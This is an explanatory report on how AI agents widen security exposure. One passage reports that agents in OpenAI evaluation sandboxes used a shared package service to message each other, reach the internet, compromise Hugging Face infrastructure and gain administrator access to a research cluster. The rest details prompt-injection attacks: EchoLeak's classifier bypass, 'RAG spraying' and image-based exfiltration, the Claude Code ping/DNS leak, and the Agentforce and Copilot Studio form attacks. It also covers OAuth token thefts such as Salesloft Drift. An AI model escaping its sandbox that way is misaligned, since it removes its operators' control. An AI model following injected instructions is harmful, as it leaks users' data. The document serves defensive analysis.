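# AI agents as a security exposure: how they widen the attack surface, how vendors plan to inventory and assess them, and what stays unprotected

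## What an AI agent is and why acting widens the attack surface

An AI agent is software in which a language model works in a loop, choosing actions that tools then carry out. The language model, the same kind of program behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command on a computer. An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents carry out some of the steps.

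Someone who tricks a chatbot gets a wrong answer, but someone who tricks an agent that can read a customer list and send email may get the list emailed to a stranger. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it or get into it. Agents enlarge the attack surface because they hold credentials while reading a lot of material that outsiders can write.

### The loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work for people "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model first writes a request for an email search. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the context, which is the text the model works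 from at each step. The model reads the results, writes the summary and requests a file write. No programmer specified this sequence, and it might have been different with a different mailbox.

Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes and updates its state, repeating until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Between steps the agent keeps a memory of the conversation and intermediate results, and some agents also keep notes between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent as a system that takes in inputs from its environment, maintains state over many turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or other agents.

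The model only requests actions on the mailbox or the disk. Other software executes or refuses each request, and many of the stronger defences operate at that step.

### MCP, and how far agents have spread

A common way for an agent to learn which tools exist is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the protocol. The agent's software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool, and the software sends the call to the server and adds the result to the model's context. Because the model reads both the descriptions and the results, whoever runs the server can put text into the model's context.

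Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The page recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and the protocol leaves the design of any approval step to whoever builds the application. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

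The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Downloads indicate developer interest but are a poor measure of how many agents are running, since one automated build can fetch the same kit many times a day.

Surveys come closer, though their results depend heavily on the question asked. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures rely on people's reports about their own employers, not on a count of agents. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them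 broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). For comparison, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper using a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, found that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Use was much higher in large firms, where agent use also seems to be growing fast.

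### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent that sends email needs permission to do so. Under delegated access, it uses a person's permissions. If that person is Maria in accounts, the agent can open whatever she can open, and the logs may well record its actions under her name. The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and permissions, which an administrator can restrict, monitor and disable without changing Maria's.

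Delegated access often uses OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one application act in another without a password, often for a long time. Maria signs in to her mail service once and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues a token to the agent's software, which attaches it to every request until the token expires or someone revokes it. The service checks that the token is valid but cannot check why the agent is requesting the mail. A thief who copies the token can usually use it too. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) summarises a report by the security company Sophos that lists OAuth tokens and AI service credentials among cybercriminals' targets.

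Large organisations want to spare their staff the approval screen. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector to an outside service once. Users then inherit access through their existing groups, and the connector is live the first time they log in. The administrator can manage connections in one place, but an employee may have an agent with access to their files without ever having decided to connect it.

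TechSpective's *AI Agents Can Work Faster Than Humans* (2025) reports the view that an agent should get very little of a person's access by default, because it lacks the person's judgement and context. Most employees can open far more than they ever do, which is harmless because they leave the rest alone out of habit. According to Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, most organisations copy all of a person's permissions to the agent, including the ones the person never uses.

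### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a company that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the company's system can still hide text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

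In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns engineers not to assume that prompt injection is like SQL injection. In SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack, someone types a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Engineers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the typed text to the database separately so that it can never run as a command. A language model has no separate channel for untrusted text. It receives the user's request, the web page and the tool's output as one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight, or try to detect attacks. Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

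He prefers an older description, the confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its privileges on behalf of a person who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume that the attack will sometimes work and consider the consequences. He says the damage can be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) likewise describes an agent's direct control over tools as amplifying this classical problem.

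The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also uses "confused deputy" for a flaw that does not depend on confusing a model. An MCP server sits between its clients and another company's service, and attackers use stolen authorisation codes to exploit that position. Flaws in login systems have conventional fixes, and the protocol's July 2026 version added several, including a rule that client software must check which authorisation server issued a code before redeeming it. An agent system can contain both kinds of confused deputy, but a patch will fix only the login flaw.

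*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, describes a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker hid a prompt in a code file. When the agent read it, it opened a settings file that held secret keys and then ran *ping*, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. *Ping* first looks up the computer's name, and the attacker had arranged for that lookup to carry the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had not included *ping* among them.

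### From vulnerability to exposure

A patch could close that particular hole by adding *ping* to the approval list. But *ping* and the file-reading function both worked as intended. The vulnerability came from giving access to both to an agent that also read text from strangers.

This is why people who assess agents tend to speak of exposures. A vulnerability is a specific weakness, while an exposure is a combination of reachability, weakness and privilege that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. For example, the same model might run in two products, one that summarises public web pages and one that can also use the user's mailbox. Both have the same weakness to hidden instructions, but only the second gives an attacker a way to send mail. Exposure management is the practice of finding assets, working out how they could be attacked, ranking the results and fixing the worst first.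 An attack path is a chain of steps from a point an attacker can reach to something valuable, and the blast radius is everything that could be harmed if one agent or credential were compromised.

### Counting the paths

Each action an agent can take adds a possible attack path from every input that outsiders can write to. Suppose an office agent reads four such inputs: incoming email, web pages, shared documents and support tickets. It can also take five actions with consequences: sending email, changing customer records, issuing refunds, posting to the company chat and running commands. An instruction planted in any input could in principle trigger any action, so there are up to 20 (4 × 5) input-to-action paths. A chatbot that reads the same inputs but can only answer has none, although its answer may still mislead the person who reads it.

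Connecting a calendar adds a fifth input, because outsiders can send invitations, and a sixth action, because the agent can create events and invite people. The number of paths from inputs to actions rises to 5 × 6 = 30. Of the ten new paths, five run from the calendar to the old actions, four from the old inputs to the calendar, and one from the calendar back to itself.

The number of paths grows faster when agents can call each other. Two separate agents of the original size, each with its own four inputs and five actions, have 40 paths in total. If each can call the other, an instruction arriving through any of the eight inputs can reach any of the ten actions, which makes 80 paths.

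| Set-up | Untrusted inputs | Consequential actions | Paths, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| The same agent with a calendar | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Two agents kept apart | 4 each | 5 each | 40 |
| Two agents that can call each other | 8 | 10 | 80 |

A third connected agent would raise the total to 180, compared with 60 for three unconnected agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's reach can depend on what other agents do under its influence, as well as on its own permissions. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access.

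These are upper bounds, and most real systems should fall well below them. A path disappears if outsiders cannot write to the input, if the agent's credentials do not cover the action, or if fixed rules outside the model block the combination. Taking away the ability to run commands removes four of the original 20 paths. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Applying the rule only to incoming email removes five paths, since a random sender has no right to issue refunds. Applying it to all four inputs removes every path, but also much of the agent's usefulness.

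Human approval is a weaker way to remove a path, because people approve things they have not understood. Another method, information flow control, labels data and blocks certain movements, such as secrets going to an outside address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is hard with a language model because the model mixes everything in its context, so the only safe assumption is that its output carries the labels of every input. Every piece of data soon has every label, and the system must either block nearly everything or ignore the labels.

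The count can also be too low. It is an upper bound only if the lists of inputs and actions are complete, and the same paper describes a case where they were not. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments with restricted network access) but shared one service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to pass messages between sandboxes and to reach the internet. They then compromised infrastructure at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. A list of the agents' approved tools would have included package downloads but not general internet access.

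Memory makes the paths even harder to count, because a document the agent reads today can affect what it does weeks later in an unrelated session. The count also doesn't reflect severity, since a path that ends in a five-dollar refund counts the same as one that ends in a deleted database.

### Do agents create risk or inherit it?

The Five Eyes governments (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have officially categorized the risks of agents, but security professionals still disagree about whether those risks are new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, had made a similar argument in July, adding that agents need their own identities, controls and accountability.

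There is decent evidence that agents get in through security weaknesses that already existed. In one survey, 67% of organisations relied heavily on static credentials such as passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens, and their incident rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of organisations with low reliance, according to an SC Media opinion piece by the people who ran the survey. This is only a correlation, and a company that is careless with credentials is probably careless elsewhere too.

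*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks and matches each to at least two long-established security principles that the product had broken. That supports Cosgrove's side, since none of the principles is new. But least privilege (give a program only what its job requires), the principle that excess permissions break, appears in the paper's table for only six of the eleven. The text adds a seventh, an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. All eleven involve a failure of information flow, in which data moved from somewhere trusted to somewhere it should not have gone. A company could therefore have removed every excess permission and still have suffered some of these attacks.

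Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare in advance which permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a user who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is finished. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in that comment box, with no access to the rest of GitLab or of the user's browser session. Nobody knows which permissions are right until the user types the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then its context may already contain a stranger's text.

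An agent can also cause harm through steps that are each allowed. Okta argues that an agent joins separate permissions into a single workflow, in which authorised steps become dangerous once someone chains them. It adds that people have broad access but take effort to deceive, while conventional software is easier to exploit reliably but has narrow access. An agent can have a person's broad access and still be as reliably exploitable as software. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Chu reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of 116 research papers, finding that attacks on agents can combine authorised actions that are each harmless alone. The survey can't establish how common such attacks are, because Chu classified the papers alone and published research is better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they usually do.

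*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes a middle position. It finds that well-understood operating system techniques would mitigate many of the weaknesses in agents, but that some risks are inherent in current designs. That seems about right on the evidence here. Inherited access explains most of the blast radius, meaning how much was within reach once something went wrong. It does not explain why an agent with valid credentials would follow a stranger's instructions, and a review of permissions will not prevent that. An agent that answers customers' email has to read what strangers write and be able to send replies, so at least one path from an outsider to an action remains even after every unnecessary permission is removed.

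## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could email an employee and get back confidential data from the employee's files and messages, without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

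Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and copies passages that look relevant into the model's context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Only people inside the company can ask Copilot questions, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to what Copilot searches by emailing them.

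### From the inbox into the answer

The attacker's email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections and block them before the model read them. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) reports that his team at Aim got past it by phrasing the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. He attributes the classifier's failure to a shortage of good training data, since an injection can be in any language or tone and on any subject. Office emails also often contain polite requests to gather documents, so the wording alone may not reveal an attack.

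The attack works only if Copilot retrieves the email, and the attacker does not know what the employee will ask. Retrieval systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in space, and fetch the passages closest to the question. A short email has only one position, so Aim's team wrote a long one, expecting the system to split it into pieces with their own positions. They repeated the same instructions under headings on topics employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

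The team had considered a subtler method, random spelling changes, which leave a text readable to a language model but can move its position a long way. With one OpenAI system for computing these positions, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the team did not know which system Copilot used, so they could not predict the positions of altered copies. The headings were enough to make Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not report how often.

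At this stage, nothing separated a stranger's email from internal documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classes this as a breach of least privilege. The paper is a case study based on public material and does not reproduce the attack.

The model then treated the email as an instruction and picked out the most sensitive information in its context, which could include the whole chat history, any files Copilot had fetched and details such as the company's name. Aim calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it as a source, so the employee had no sign that an outside message had shaped the answer.

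### How the data got out

Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so the attacker needed another way to get data out. Aim's team used a web address, which can carry extra text after the site's name that the receiving server can record. If the model writes a link to the attacker's server with a secret at the end, anyone who clicks the link sends the secret to the attacker.

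Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But the filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation Copilot's answers use. Markdown also allows a label in the text with the address further down, and the filter missed links written that way. The attack now worked, but only if the user clicked the link.

An image removes the need for a click, because a browser fetches a picture as soon as it displays the page. The filter had the same gap for images. However, the page's content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's server was not on it. The team searched the approved sites for one that would forward a request. They found a SharePoint service that would do so, but only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.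 A Teams service for fetching web content worked without that step. The browser requested an image from Microsoft's own server, which then requested it from the attacker's server, with the secret included in the image's address.

Accounts differ slightly on what "zero-click" means here. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests that the email only had to arrive. Ravia, like Reddy and Gujral, describes Copilot retrieving the email when the employee asks it something. By this account, the employee had to use Copilot for ordinary work but didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything, so someone who never used Copilot would presumably have been safe.

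### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, after studying how Copilot worked for about three months. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found further problems in May. He said the process took five months in total, which he called very high for a flaw of this kind, and that it had taken time to find and brief the right teams at Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, a few weeks before the disclosure.

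Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install a fix. A copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as fully mitigated but does not explain how Microsoft fixed it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips label-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some answers.

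There is no known evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and the advisory marks the flaw as not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). These statements probably all depend on Microsoft, which holds the server logs. Still, Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until shortly before the disclosure.

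Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In both ratings, the attack is simple and needs no privileges or user action. The ratings differ mainly on whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft's higher score seems more accurate because the assistant can draw on a person's mail, files and chats.

### Why an inventory would not have stopped it

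A complete agent inventory, in a registry such as Microsoft's Agent 365, would have included Copilot as an approved product, with an owner and an accurate list of the data it could read. The attack needed no unapproved software or stolen password. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented it.

EchoLeak shows that the previous section's count of paths from untrusted inputs to consequential actions can be too low. An assistant that only answers questions would have a count of zero, but displaying Copilot's answer made the employee's browser send an external request. A list of Copilot's actions might therefore have been falsely reassuring, since few people drawing up an inventory would think to include displaying images.

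An inventory can still help a company limit the damage by showing which files Copilot can reach. Administrators can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them (Microsoft, 2025), and files kept out of the model's context cannot leak from it.

### Similar flaws in agent builders

In 2026 the security firm Capsule Security disclosed comparable flaws in two products that companies use to build their own agents. It named the one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio ShareLeak and the one in Salesforce's Agentforce PipeLeak. Both attacks started with a form, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). In the Salesforce case, it was a public sales enquiry form that accepted any text. An agent that later processed the enquiry could follow instructions in it and email out customer records, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft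 and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Because these agents could send email, an attacker didn't need EchoLeak's more elaborate method of sending data out through an image.

Claw Times reports that Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January 2026, 52 days after Capsule reported it. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario, and it made human confirmation the default when agents take actions by email.

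In September researchers disclosed another set of flaws in Agentforce, called SalesBleed. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that a malicious instruction stayed in a sales record until an employee asked the agent to process it. The data left through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). The attack on Claude Code in the previous section also sent data out through DNS. Asking a person to confirm each email does not stop data from leaving this way.

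### How often injection succeeds

A disclosed flaw proves that an attack can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against web agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The attacker controlled only web page content. The study compared a single agent with a team of agents that could delegate work to each other, keeping the task, tools and browser the same.

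The researchers ran three attacks. One page was designed to make the agent enter saved passwords, and another to make it upload the tokens that keep a user logged in. The third attack, the "Telephone Loop", got agents to reveal their roles, then used those roles to make them pass a task around in circles. It had no effect on single agents. Against teams, it succeeded 80% of the time on average across three of the models, which never detected it in the basic set-up. Sonnet 4.6 resisted and detected the attack in 92% of cases.

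Malla and Siby also tried prompt hardening, which strengthens the agent's standing instructions against attack. It cut the attack success rate against one model from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly. Turning on the models' reasoning mode did not make them less susceptible.

The loop behind the 80% figure wastes computing budget and stops the agents from finishing, but it steals no data, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that an email like Aim's would work. The tests also left out the filters and network rules that surround a commercial assistant, and newer models have since replaced all four models tested. The results are better evidence of how widely resistance varies between models than of the current risk to a Copilot user.

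### What layered defences can do

In its published strategy, Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed. It uses both probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Its classifier is probabilistic, as is Spotlighting, a technique that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Spotlighting can put random delimiters around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode all of it. Deterministic defences include access controls and blocking known exits such as untrusted images. Where neither kind is enough, Microsoft requires the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

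One argument for layered defenses is that few attacks get past all of them. If three independent filters each stop 90% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Aim's team had to defeat several safeguards in a row, and any one of them could have stopped the attack. There are also some signs of progress. Sonnet 4.6 resisted an attack that worked on its predecessor, and Microsoft patched ShareLeak in about a third of the time Gruss gives for EchoLeak, though ShareLeak may have been easier to fix.

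But the arithmetic holds only if attacks are random with respect to the filters, and a patient attacker studies each filter to find a case it does not cover. An attack that succeeds once can then be reused, and CISA recorded EchoLeak as automatable. Deterministic rules have gaps too, as the link filter and the image policy did. The filter did not cover one way of writing a link, and the policy trusted a site that would fetch content from anywhere.

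Reddy and Gujral map eight defences against the steps of the attack. In their table, a strict content security policy stops the zero-click leak, but separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt is not enough on its own. They ran no experiments and reasoned from public descriptions. Their assessment fits the history of the attack, in which the model had already followed the email's instructions and only the rules about images could still prevent the leak.

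Whether an agent's action needs human approval depends on whether the vendor considers it harmless. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain external images, and opening a message could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

Researchers have kept finding ways to attack Copilot. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack chain that could steal emails, files and login codes after a single click. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, lists the flaw as fully mitigated. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new zero-click chains that, like EchoLeak, began with emails. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the successor to the Aim team that found EchoLeak. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click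 attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a campaign to steal data from victims, but Simonovich presents the chains as his lab's own research.

Microsoft says it looks for variants when it fixes a reported flaw, so three more chains in the same product are fairly strong evidence that a thorough search is hard. Gruss blames the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context, and argues that the lasting remedy is a redesign. Aim has an interest in stressing the risk because it sells protection for agents, but Microsoft also advises customers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

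One defense is to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers unless the user asks for it. Reddy and Gujral think this would have stopped EchoLeak by design. But a request to summarize today's messages would still bring the attacker's email into the context.

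## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens from a chat agent's integrations

In August 2025 intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. They had stolen the tokens from Salesloft, a sales software company whose AI chat agent, Drift, chats with visitors to customers' websites. Customers connect Drift to other services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests.

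The Drift intruders stole tokens that Salesloft held, which gave them access to its customers' systems. EchoLeak relied on a model following a stranger's instructions, but the Drift intruders didn't need to deceive a model or even open the chat window.

### From a code repository to the tokens

Salesloft's *Trust Center* site describes the attack as reconstructed by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows (jobs that GitHub runs automatically). They then entered the Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

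The intruders' route from one step to the next is less clear. In *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), the security company SpecterOps says they moved from GitHub to AWS using access keys that Salesloft had stored in its repositories. SpecterOps acknowledges that its reconstruction includes informed speculation, but the clean-up did include replacing secrets found in code. When CyberScoop covered the case that September, Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's closing summary does not explain it either.

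### What the intruders looked for

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the group Google tracks as UNC6395 exported large volumes of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The group first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. In separate later queries, it requested the details of 20 active users, starting with the most recent to log in, and up to 10,000 cases.

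The Google researchers think the group mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the group searched it for AWS access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. According to SpecterOps, many companies had such secrets in their Salesforce records, often in case notes. An attacker with a stolen Drift token could therefore get into systems that Drift had never connected to.

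The losses depended on what each customer had connected and stored. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the company's losses as mostly business contact details, internal sales information and basic case data. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce system was untouched but one email account was exposed through Drift Email, a separate integration. Google confirmed that on 9 August the group read mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The group could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift.

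Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A later article in The Hacker News (2025), from early September, counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any affected companies that had not disclosed it.

### Why the theft looked like normal use

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second factor, such as a code on a phone, at login, could not stop the Drift intruders because they never logged in. They sent Salesforce valid tokens issued to Drift, an application its customers had approved, and requested records through the same interface Drift used.

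The requests did differ from Drift's own in other ways. Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, so a successful connection from anywhere else was suspect. Of the 20 malicious addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. One of the intruders' programs sent the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" with its requests. The group deleted its query jobs, but the logs remained.

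A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's IP addresses would have blocked these requests. The rule might not have been enough by itself, because intruders inside Drift's AWS environment could perhaps have sent their queries from there.

### Why one supplier's compromise reached hundreds of customers

Each customer approved Drift separately, but Salesloft kept the resulting tokens in its own systems. A customer's Salesforce data was only as safe as Salesloft's AWS environment, which was only as safe as its GitHub account. SpecterOps calls this a breach of the clean source principle, which holds that anything a system depends on for its security must be as trustworthy as the system itself. A customer that reviewed its own Salesforce settings would have found an approved application with the expected permissions, because the weakness was in Salesloft's code repository, which the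 customer could not inspect.

A scripted chatbot with the same tokens would have exposed the same data, so the breach did not depend on Drift being an AI product. But agents are more useful when they can reach more systems, so companies that supply them are likely to accumulate many of their customers' tokens.

### Shorter tokens, narrower scopes and revocation

OAuth commonly uses two kinds of token. An application attaches an access token, which may expire within hours, to each request. It exchanges a longer-lasting refresh token for new access tokens without asking the user again. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to set session timeouts in Salesforce, which limit how long a stolen session works. But the Drift intruders also took refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have stopped them.

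Short-lived refresh tokens might have helped more. UpGuard relays a timeline from Cloudflare, an internet company that was one of the victims. In that timeline, the intruders explored Cloudflare's data on 9 and 13 August and took it on 17 August. A one-day token copied before 9 August would have expired long before the theft, but the intruders could have stolen new ones if they still had access to Drift's AWS environment. Mandiant's timeline for the whole intrusion runs to 5 September.

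Scopes are the permissions an application requests on the approval screen, and the account it connects through may limit its access further. A website chat agent plausibly needs to look up contacts and record new ones. Its need for thousands of old support cases is less obvious, unless the customer uses it for support. Customers who had blocked Drift from reading their cases would still have lost contact details, but far fewer of the passwords and keys the group was searching for. Of the three measures, restricting access in this way would probably have reduced the harm most.

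On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last date Google gives for the thefts. Salesloft believed then that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the email tokens had been stolen and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email tokens nearly three weeks after the intruders had used them.

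Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. It also replaced the secret client keys that Drift uses to identify itself to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift with API keys they managed themselves had to revoke each key in the connected service.

Cancelling Drift's tokens could not recover stolen data, and it did not disable an AWS key that the intruders had found in a support case. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, warns that resetting a hacked account's password and second factor can leave a granted token working. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described what can happen when nobody revokes a leaked credential. Attackers used a master key for LiteLLM, software that routes requests to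 different AI models, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious package that stole more credentials.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The closest 2026 parallel to Drift began with a product that few of the victims' security teams would have known about, an office suite for consumers that the start-up Context.ai released in June 2025. Its AI agents built documents and could act in a user's other applications. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026.

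Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company found an intruder in its AWS environment in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from the cloud hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment could not by itself cancel those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account.

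Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into the employee's Vercel account, and then decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back. The attacker obtained variables that were not marked as sensitive.

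Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply-chain attack because it passed from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. Narrower permissions would probably have helped more here than in the Drift case, because one employee's approval gave attackers a path to everyone else's secrets. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, about six months after disclosing it.

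### Stolen agent access, stolen AI keys and attackers who use AI

Suppliers that do not sell agents have also lost tokens in this way. *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* (Silverman) describes a late-2025 incident in which Salesforce revoked refresh tokens for applications from Gainsight, a customer-success software company. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an intruder used the integrations of Klue, a market intelligence platform, to reach its clients' sales data. At least five cybersecurity firms were among the victims, according to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026).

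SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) links Drift, Gainsight and Klue to one criminal group, ShinyHunters, and reports up to 700 victims in total over a year. Google's figure of more than 700 covers the Drift theft alone, so at least one figure must be inexact.

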